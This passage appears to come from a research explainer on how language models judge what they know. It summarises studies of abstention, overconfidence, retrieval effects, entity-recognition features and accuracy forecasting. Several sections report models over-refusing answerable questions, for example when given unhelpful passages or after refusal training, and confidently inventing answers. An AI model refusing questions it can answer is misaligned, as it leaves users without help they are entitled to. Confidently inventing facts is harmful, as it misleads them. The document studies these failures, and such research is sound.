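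The assumption fails in the last row. For ChatGPT on HotpotQA, the formula implies that the model approved only 17% of its right answers but 63% of its wrong ones. That would be very strange, and it is more likely that the model often replied "Unknown". If it approved 85% of its right answers, about a quarter of all its verdicts must have been "Unknown" on wrong answers.

### How general the overconfidence was

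Ren and colleagues concluded that models are overconfident both about which questions they can answer and about whether their answers are right. The 2023 figures support both conclusions. In all six cases, the model attempted more questions than it could answer and judged more of its answers to be right than actually were. Davinci003, for example, attempted 73% of Natural Questions and judged 71% of its answers to be right, but only 26% were.

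The final version doesn't fit the claim as well. ChatGPT gave up on 78.4% of HotpotQA questions and, when made to answer, failed on 79.2%, so it abstained about as often as it should have, though not necessarily on the right questions. In the 2023 results for the same dataset, it would have correctly answered about 10% of the questions it gave up on, and it was wrong on two thirds of those it attempted. These mistakes are failures to discriminate between questions it could answer and questions it couldn't.

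GPT-4 behaved quite differently. On Natural Questions its exact match was about 34%, hardly better than ChatGPT's, but it gave up on only 15.2% of the questions, compared with 57.4% for ChatGPT. Measured this way, GPT-4 was very overconfident before answering and ChatGPT only mildly so.

ChatGPT's give-up rate on Natural Questions also rose between versions, from 32% to 57%, while its exact match rose only from 31% to 33%. The cause is unclear because the model release, the sample of questions and the prompt all changed. The new prompt wording seems unlikely to be the cause, since asking whether the model "can" answer, rather than whether it is "sure", should lead to more attempts. Even so, two models with nearly the same exact match could differ greatly in how often they abstained.

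The evidence for overconfidence after answering is more consistent. In the final version, ChatGPT judged 84% of its Natural Questions answers correct, but only 33% were. Part of that difference probably comes from the grading.

### Weaknesses in the design

Exact match marks some right answers as wrong, for example when the model gives a fuller name than the answer list does. The researchers therefore also reported F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with an accepted answer. On Natural Questions in 2023, ChatGPT scored 42.1 on F1 and 30.9 on exact match, so many of the answers marked wrong shared words with a right one. Some of these are real mistakes, such as the right surname with the wrong first name, but others are surely correct answers in a different form.

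Strict grading makes the after-answer check look worse than it is, because approving a right answer counts as a mistake if the answer was graded wrong. Suppose 50 of the 269 approved answers that were graded wrong were actually right. ChatGPT would then have approved 94% of its right answers and 77% of its wrong ones, and the gap would grow from 11 points to 16. For this reason, some later researchers use a language model to grade answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first look for a clear match with an accepted answer, then pass unclear cases to a model, which handles variations in form better.

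The before-answer prompt also asks for the answer, so it doesn't produce a separate forecast. The researchers then grade the answer the model gives to another prompt, which may differ from the answer it gives to this one. A low give-up rate could therefore mean that the model judged its knowledge badly, or that it tends to follow a question with an answer.

Both judgement prompts also offer "Unknown" as an option, which may lead a model to choose it. The after-answer prompt is also easy to misread. "If no" refers to whether the model can judge the answer, but a model could interpret it as referring to whether the answer is correct, and so reply "Unknown" instead of "False". This misreading would explain the odd HotpotQA figures.

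Some of the published numbers also look unreliable. In the final version, Mistral's figures differ between the main closed-book results and a later comparison of different kinds of documents. The 2023 version gives ChatGPT the same Eval-Right and Eval-Acc scores, to two decimal places, for two sources of documents, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem affects the ChatGPT counts above, but small differences between rows deserve little weight.

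### What relevant documents changed

Ren and colleagues then repeated all three stages with documents in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program looked through 21 million Wikipedia passages and put ten of them before the question. With the best search program they tried, at least one of the ten passages contained an accepted answer for about 80% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset. The prompts told the models to use the passages or their own knowledge, so a model could still answer when the passages didn't help.

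The models mostly answered better with these documents. In the 2023 version, Davinci003's exact-match score on Natural Questions rose from 26% to 41%, and ChatGPT's from 31% to 36%. On TriviaQA, where ChatGPT already answered most questions correctly, the documents lowered its score from 75% to 70%. The researchers read through the new mistakes and found that ChatGPT had often copied a wrong answer from a passage.

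On Natural Questions, the documents reduced the share of questions that Davinci003 gave up on before answering from 27% to 15%, and ChatGPT's share from 32% to 28%. Both models also got more of their attempts right, which Ren and colleagues took as a sign that the documents had improved the models' sense of what they could answer. But as with P(True) in the Anthropic study, success on attempts can rise just because a model can answer more questions. The difference between how often each model attempted questions it got right and questions it got wrong changed little, falling from 18 percentage points to 16 for Davinci003 and rising from 24 to 29 for ChatGPT.

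The documents helped much more with the check after answering. With them, Davinci003 approved 48% of its answers instead of 71%, although more of the answers were right. The gap between its approval rates for right and wrong answers grew from 18 points to 40, and ChatGPT's grew from 2 to 19. These gaps again assume that every verdict was "True" or "False", but there would still be a narrow improvement even if that assumption were as wrong as the published figures allow. Documents probably help at this stage because the model can compare a specific answer with the text, which is easier than judging the answer from memory.

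In another test, the researchers had ChatGPT write the documents from its own memory. When ChatGPT itself was answering, these documents looked like evidence but added no outside information, yet they were enough to make it answer far more often. Its give-up rate fell from 32% to 8% on Natural Questions and from 66% to 13% on HotpotQA, while its exact match rose by only 2 and 7 points. It also became worse at choosing which questions to answer, as the gap in attempts shrank from 24 points to 10 on Natural Questions and from 36 to 14 on HotpotQA.

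The researchers also used the before-answer judgement to decide when to supply documents, giving them only for the questions that ChatGPT gave up on without them. ChatGPT got fewer answers right this way than when it received documents every time, as expected from a model that attempted 60% of the questions it could not answer. The researchers got better results by showing ChatGPT the documents before asking for its judgement, and removing them if it still gave up.

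### Documents that do not contain the answer

Ren and colleagues varied the relevance of the ten passages to see what the models were responding to. Some sets contained the right answer. The sets without it were closely related to the question, loosely related, or picked at random from Wikipedia. The table shows the 2023 results on Natural Questions as percentages.

| Passages supplied | Davinci003: exact match | Davinci003: gave up | Davinci003: approved | ChatGPT: exact match | ChatGPT: gave up | ChatGPT: approved |
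|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 27 | 71 | 31 | 32 | 87 |
| Contain the answer | 52 | 15 | 51 | 46 | 24 | 67 |
| Closely related, no answer | 12 | 20 | 31 | 11 | 47 | 51 |
| Loosely related, no answer | 13 | 40 | 25 | 9 | 66 | 49 |
| Random | 24 | 88 | 22 | 13 | 91 | 50 |

Davinci003 abstained less often when the passages it was given did more harm to its answers. Closely related passages did the most harm, cutting exact match to 12%, but the model abstained on only 20% of questions. With random passages, exact match was almost unchanged at 24%, but the model abstained on 88% of questions. Since it attempted only 12% of all questions, it must have abstained on at least half of those it could still answer.

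GPT-4 showed the same pattern in the final version. Adding random, unrelated passages to the top of the prompt raised its give-up rate from 15.2% to 71.4%, but its exact match when made to answer stayed near 34%. A user who saw only the abstentions would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 had lost most of its knowledge of the subject.

One possible explanation is that the model treats the task as answering from the passages, despite the instruction to use its own knowledge too. In that case, "Unknown" would mean that the answer isn't in the text. The answering prompt for GPT-4, by contrast, demanded a "speculative yet plausible" reply if the passages did not contain the answer. One result therefore measures what GPT-4 can answer when it must reply, and the other measures what it does answer when it may decline.

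### Why documents sometimes reduce abstention

Joren and colleagues found the opposite effect in stronger models. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions, GPT-4o on 34.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all of them. With documents, these rates fell to 52%, 31.2% and 18.6%. Many of the extra answers were right, but the models also gave wrong answers when the documents were not enough to answer the question. The researchers suggest that any text in the prompt may make a model more confident.

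That explanation is incomplete, because random passages made GPT-4 abstain more. The two studies used different documents. Joren and colleagues took passages from a search program or from the dataset's own sources, so even the insufficient ones were usually about the right subject. The starting abstention rates also differed. GPT-4 started at 15.2%, so its rate could rise a lot, whereas the rate of a model that abstains on every question can only fall.

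In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) later asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which disease a drug treats, changing only the passage supplied with each question. The questions were multiple-choice and included "not enough information" as an option. A page about the drug that mentioned neither the disease nor its broader family raised abstention by 28.5 points over the closed-book rate. A page that named only the family raised abstention by 14.7 points. For example, the page might say that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia when the answer is a specific inherited form of it.

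The researchers then edited 130 pages that named the right disease. In one version they replaced the disease's name with the name of its disease family, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models abstained 17.4 points less often with the family name than with the deletion, and gave more wrong answers. So a partial answer makes the models less likely to abstain, even when it isn't enough to answer the question. The confidence scores were poor at distinguishing the resulting errors from correct answers, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.72 on pages that named only the family, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 on pages that named the disease.

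Passages that support a wrong answer cause even more trouble. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with explicit instructions to abstain when evidence was lacking. The models reliably abstained when the evidence was missing. When Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer, they still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The models were checking whether the passages contained an answer but could not reliably detect whether it was true.

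Irrelevant text can also distort confidence after the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage that contained the right answer, either alone or with two irrelevant ones. With the extra passages, the models stated higher confidence on average, but their confidence was less reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This differs from the result before answering, where random passages made models more cautious. Here the models always had one good passage, so the extra text may have looked like more support for it.

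### Refusing questions the model can answer

Ren and colleagues counted a question as known if the model got it right in a single try. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted questions more carefully in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, presented at the AI conference AAAI 2026. They asked each question repeatedly without providing documents and used the results to sort the questions into four levels, from highly known to unknown. They reasoned that a model should answer questions in the top two levels and refuse the rest, so they counted a refusal in the top two levels as an over-refusal.

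When given no documents, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, refused only 2.7% of questions on a Chinese test set, and none that it should have answered. The researchers then added ten passages that resembled the question but did not contain the answer. Refusals rose to 36.3%, and the model refused 35.5% of the questions it should have answered. When the researchers replaced one of the ten passages with one that contained the answer, the refusals disappeared and 86.3% of the model's answers were right.

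With ten unhelpful passages, about half of Qwen's refusals fell on questions it should have refused. Calculating from the published figures, it refused roughly 37% of those questions, almost the same as the 35.5% it refused among the ones it should have answered, so its refusals were almost unrelated to what it knew. The share of its answers that were right also fell from 41.1% to 16.8%. Unlike GPT-4 with random passages, Qwen both refused too much and was misled. The 2023 results with random passages had already shown over-refusal in Davinci003, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a new observation.

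The passages also affected confidence in the remaining answers. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question, used their agreement as the confidence score, and measured the quality of that score by Brier score. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on English questions, the Brier score worsened from 0.127 without documents to 0.192 with ten unhelpful passages, and improved to 0.026 when one of the ten was useful. Part of that improvement comes from the questions being easier to answer, because a model that is nearly always right and nearly always confident gets a good Brier score even if it doesn't recognise its mistakes.

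Training a model to say "I don't know" could make over-refusal worse. The researchers used a method called R-tuning to train Qwen to decline questions it had previously missed. With ten unhelpful passages, the trained model refused 67.8% of the questions it should have answered, nearly twice as many as before. The researchers also tried including unhelpful passages in the training examples, along with the right answer where the model knew it and a refusal where it did not. Over-refusal then fell to 27.0%, and the share of replies that were either a right answer or a proper refusal rose from 29.0% to 62.0%. But the same training made the model less likely to use good evidence. When one passage contained the answer, this share fell from 86.3% to 78.7%.

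Zhou and colleagues also tried a remedy that treats the model's memory and the documents separately. Their program first measures the model's uncertainty without the documents, then how much the documents change it. It uses both measurements to decide whether the model should answer from memory, answer from the documents, or refuse. They compared this with a simpler rule, under which the model refuses whenever its uncertainty with the documents is high. With ten unhelpful passages, the original Qwen model refused 77.0% of the questions it should have answered under the simpler rule, and 28.2% under the two-step method.

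## What happens inside a model as it answers or declines

Random passages made GPT-4 abstain far more often, although it could still answer about as many questions, so something besides missing knowledge must influence whether a model declines. Researchers have looked for this influence in models' activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model Anthropic released in October 2024, came to answer some questions about people and decline others.

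### Tracing a single answer

The researchers considered individual neurons hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a replacement model that approximates Claude's computation with 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a small share of text and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph showing which features raise or lower the activity of others, leading up to the model's next token.

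For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones inside Claude itself, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

### Declining as the default

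Lindsey and colleagues used "Michael Batkin" as an example of an unfamiliar name. Given the bare sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, Claude continued with "pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a chat question, Claude apologised and said it could find no definite record of a sports figure by that name. They attribute the apology to Claude's later training as an assistant.

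In the graph for the chat question, the mention of sport activates features that make the name of a sport more likely. But a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" makes an apology more likely, and its effect is stronger here. Features that respond to the chat format in general activate the "can't answer" group, so it appears to be active for any question unless something suppresses it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe declining as the default. The words of the name also activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.

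When Claude is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate two other groups of features, labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These suppress the "can't answer" features. The features for sports determine the reply, and Claude answers "Basketball".

The results of the interventions mostly fitted this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question. The researchers had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get clear effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

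### A familiar name with a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Claude declined to answer when they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. For Karpathy, several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually declined. The researchers think Claude recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off its default of declining even though it didn't have the fact. Once it had begun to answer, a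 famous paper on the right subject was a plausible continuation. If this is right, the label "known answer" is too strong, because the features respond to a familiar person whether or not the model can produce the requested fact.

It is unclear how far these examples generalise. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those successes. The cases are evidence that such a mechanism exists in Claude, but we can't use them to estimate how many of its made-up answers arise this way. The graphs also leave out how Claude computes its attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another, because the replacement model simply copies them. A graph therefore can't show why facts about a name did or didn't reach the end of the prompt.

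### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that covers many more names and also examines attention. The researchers studied two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they excluded the rest.

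They then took the activations at the last token of each name and broke them down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. For each feature *j* and type of entity *t*, they calculated the share of known names on which it was active, minus the share of unknown names. A feature's overall score was its worst result across the four types:

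$$s_j = \min_t \left(f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}\right)$$

The feature with the highest score is the best general detector of known names, and reversing the subtraction in the score gives the best detector of unknown names. The unknown-name feature responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". The best detectors were in the middle layers.

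To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some of them. Boosting the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them, while boosting the known-name feature made it decline slightly fewer. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Boosting the known-name feature also made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. The effects were weaker in the other two models. The boosts were about twice the size of the activations themselves.

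The researchers had found the features in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing detector of familiar names to a new behaviour, which is consistent with the account of Claude.

The detector also affects retrieval. Attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and some of them copy facts about an entity to the place where the answer begins. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Boosting the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. A model that doesn't recognise a name may therefore make less use of whatever it has learned about that entity.

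### Models that answer by default

Not every model declines by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. It declined 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It never declined a question about an obscure older fact, although it got about two thirds of those wrong. Refusals had recognisable features in its activations, but a search through 32,768 features found none that marked made-up answers in general. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude on the recent events, declining 97.5% of the questions that it failed to answer correctly. The difference between the models probably comes from their chat training, which varies between developers.

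*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) supports this with a wider comparison of how well a panel of models recognised different groups of people. Refusals were common for groups that few models recognised and almost absent for famous ones, but some models wrote a confident biography every time.

The work on Qwen also shows that steering experiments can overstate how far a direction controls refusal. When the researcher pushed activations towards refusal on questions the model had got wrong, the strongest push made every reply begin with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of". Yet only 30% of the replies were refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Making the model start with those words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins, and the opening words account for the refusals that follow.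 Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so their count could include some replies that go on to answer.

Pushing in the opposite direction turned 77% of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all its correct answers intact. Evidently, the model could have given correct answers to few of the questions it had refused.

### Why familiarity is a poor guide to single facts

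In most of these experiments, familiar names and known facts go together. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) separated the two using four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts asked who or what something was, using names that were famous, real but obscure, or invented. Brzezinka measured how concentrated the models' activity was in a few neurons before they answered. This measure distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 at every model size, and famous names from obscure ones at least as well.

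The smallest model could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it got most of the famous athletes wrong. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of famous athletes (out of 42) about whom all five sampled answers were correct was 0, 2, 10 and 19. This grading was harsh, partly because answers cut short by the length limit counted as wrong, but more lenient grading still gave only 6, 16, 24 and 33. Within the famous group, the concentration measure predicted errors no better than the model's uncertainty about its first word. The models also made almost no use of the familiarity signal when deciding whether to answer. They declined only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of which were about invented people.

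Some errors about familiar names look almost the same inside the model as correct recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which appear together so often in training text that a model may correctly say Obama studied there and wrongly say he was born there. When a model invents a birthplace for an unknown person, it has no such association to draw on.

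To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. In LLaMA-3-8B, existing methods for detecting errors reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. After being trained to decline, the model declined on 82% of the unassociated errors and 33% of the associated ones. Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct recall is built in, because the researchers sorted the errors by the model's internal processing. But they found the same resemblance when they instead altered the activations at the name and at the end of the prompt.

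A subject's popularity affects which kind of error occurs. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of all mistakes. The errors that are hardest to detect are therefore most common on the subjects people are most likely to ask about.

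Fame alone doesn't explain such mistakes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate. Errors were less common when the wrong candidate was more famous, falling from 13.5% to 8.2% in one GPT configuration. The mistakes seem to come instead from learned links between a person and a particular institution, award or field, like the link between Obama and Chicago. The experiment concerns which name a model chooses, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a familiar name can switch off a refusal.

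### Right answers that a model does not give

A wrong answer also need not mean that the model lacks the fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge of a fact as the ability to score right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they collected candidate answers and formed every pair of a right and a wrong one. The model's knowledge, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

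$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the right answer scored higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

The result depends on where the scores come from. For expressed (external) knowledge, the researchers used output probabilities, either the probability of generating the answer or P(True), the measure from Anthropic's 2022 study. For internal knowledge, they trained a probe on the model's activations as it reads the question and a candidate answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external one.

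One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
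| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, yet the probe scores the two correct answers highest. All the probe's scores are below 0.5, so someone who accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would reject them all.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers per question. The probe gave a higher *K* than any output score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

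For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, and the researchers added the right answer to the list. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been on the list.

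### How hidden the knowledge is

The researchers trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions, an advantage the output scores did not have. This may explain part of the gap.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, raise the broader objection that much of what looks like hidden knowledge can already be read from a model's output scores. They asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model said yes every time, although only half did. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" already gave 0.89. The model leaned so strongly towards "yes" that this information never changed its answer. Moving the threshold for answering "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an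 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

This matters for any study that compares a probe with a model's final yes-or-no answer. It matters less for Gekhman and colleagues' result, because *K* compares answers to the same question, and moving a threshold doesn't change their order. Their probe also did better than P(True), which comes from the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues tested logic and spatial reasoning, too, which may differ from recalling facts. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to output signals improved AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. The activations seem to hold some information that the output signals lack, but often not much.

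Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for unexpressed knowledge without using activations. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original passage for each, cut off just before the fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it or answer a question about it placed after the same passage. A fact counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of these asked about the fact in reverse: if the text says which club a band first played at, the reverse question asks which band first played there.

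GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. This is partly because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but counted as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. But the failures were also more common for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from these pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% from popular ones. When models designed for reasoning could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that seems hidden in activations may be recoverable with the right prompt.

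### Consequences for the three stages

A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at a name can't depend on later words. In "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", a feature at the name is active before the model has processed the words that specify the missing fact. A chat question may mention the sport first, which would allow a more specific check, but the Karpathy example suggests that recognizing the name can still determine whether the model answers.

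If a model judged before answering whether it knew a fact by how familiar the subject was, it would still do well on an ordinary test. In data from Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B was right on 52% of questions about the most popular subjects and 5% of those about the least popular, so it would appear to know its limits if it attempted only the first group. Asking several questions about the same person would expose the weakness, because familiarity stays the same while the model knows only some of the facts. The model would also decline to give facts it knows about obscure people. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that abstaining when familiarity is weak affects little-known subjects more.

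When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew each entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Boosting the name features changed this reply only slightly, so a model's forecast and its decision to decline may draw on different signals. The researchers also found a separate feature in an older Gemma chat model that distinguished right answers from wrong ones before the model gave them, with an AUROC of 0.73. Probes that predict correctness from the question may pick up signals like this as well as familiarity.

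After answering, the model has a specific candidate to judge, which can be easier than recalling one. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reverse questions were harder than direct ones when models had to produce the answer, but generally no harder when they could choose from a list. In every setting Gekhman and colleagues tested, P(True) ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did. The check still fails where a wrong answer has strong associations, as when P(True) scored both "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" at 0.98. When the model has answered a question wrongly, even a perfect check can only reject the answer. To correct the mistake, the model would have to produce the right answer on another try, and on more than half of these questions it failed to do so in 1,000 attempts.

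## Training models to predict their own accuracy before they answer

Language models are often poor at estimating the chance that they will answer a question correctly. Anthropic found in 2022 that training a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, can improve these estimates a great deal. But better estimates don't show what the model has learned to detect. It may recognise facts it has stored, subjects it is weak in, or questions that nearly every model gets wrong. In September 2026, Yax and colleagues published an experiment that distinguishes between some of these possibilities.

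### Building the forecast

The researchers used ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families, all small enough to train on a single graphics processor. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam; MedMCQA, a set of medical questions; and a program that generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had four-option and ten-option versions, which made five datasets with MedMCQA.

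The models had to answer with an option letter, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers took the probability a model gave the right letter as its accuracy on that question. If a model gives the right letter a probability of 70%, its accuracy is 0.7, which the forecast should match. Measuring accuracy this way takes a single run of the model, whereas P(IK) needed 30 sampled answers.

To produce forecasts, the researchers copied each model and added a linear probe that turns the copy's final activations into a number between 0 and 1. They trained the probe together with a small set of extra parameters inside the copy to minimise the squared difference between the forecast and the original model's accuracy. After training, the copy can forecast but no longer answer questions. It sees the answer options as well as the question, so it could work out an answer internally before making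 its forecast.

The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data, because a random split would have put very similar questions in the training and test sets. On MMLU-Pro, the models were trained on 11 subjects, including law and physics, and tested on history, philosophy and computer science. In medicine, they were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, they were trained on eight kinds of problem and tested on the ninth, multiplication by a one-digit number. The researchers compared 10,000 possible splits and chose one where the models were about equally accurate on the training and test questions, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the comparison.

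### Tracking accuracy or tracking consistency

Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). After training, the correlation on the test topics averaged 0.73, and it improved for every model on every dataset. Some of the gain may come from using stated percentages for the first figure and a probe for the second.

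On many questions, however, the forecast matched something else better than it matched accuracy. Yax and colleagues call it output consistency, and it measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. For a question with *M* options to which the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, it is

$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

This is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. Suppose three imaginary models have to name the capital of Australia:

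| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Model C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

A forecast based on consistency gives A and B the same high score and C the lowest, although C is 25 times as likely as B to be right. Asking B again doesn't help, because it would answer Sydney about 97 times in 100. Consistency is still a useful signal for a model that is usually right, because the option it strongly favours is usually correct. It fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, which is the kind of error users most need a warning about. Familiar but false associations, such as the idea that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, probably cause many of these errors.

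The trained models behaved much like this on medical questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the forecast correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model almost always chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's real accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, the forecast correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

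The other models generally followed the same pattern. On the medical and MMLU-Pro questions, the forecast's correlation with consistency was on average 0.12 higher than its correlation with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher.

### How far accuracy tracking reaches

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. Easy multiplication is similar to easy addition and harder multiplication, while philosophy is very different from physics. To test this explanation, they ran every trained model on all five datasets. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on the medical and MMLU-Pro questions. Predictions from models trained on medical or MMLU-Pro questions tracked consistency on all five datasets.

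The researchers also measured each test question's distance from its 100 nearest training questions, using a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The farther a question was from those training questions, the more the forecast tended to match consistency instead of accuracy (correlation 0.49).

The forecasts began to track consistency early in training. With more training on MMLU-Pro and medicine, they came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the test topics they still matched consistency better than accuracy. The researchers compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outside observer who has learned from past results which topics the model does well on. They see consistency tracking as closer to introspection, because it draws on information about the model's own state.

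The evidence that forecasts track accuracy near the training data is weaker for factual questions than the overall result suggests. Arithmetic, which isn't recall of facts, was the only source where forecasts tracked accuracy better than consistency on new questions across a whole test set. A further experiment suggests that arithmetic also accounts for much of the trend with distance from the training data. The researchers moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, because a probe at the end might pick up the answer probabilities that the network is about to produce. Forecasts tracked consistency as strongly as before, so those probabilities probably don't explain the consistency tracking. But the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared, and the correlation with distance fell from 0.49 to 0.07.

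### A shared sense of difficulty

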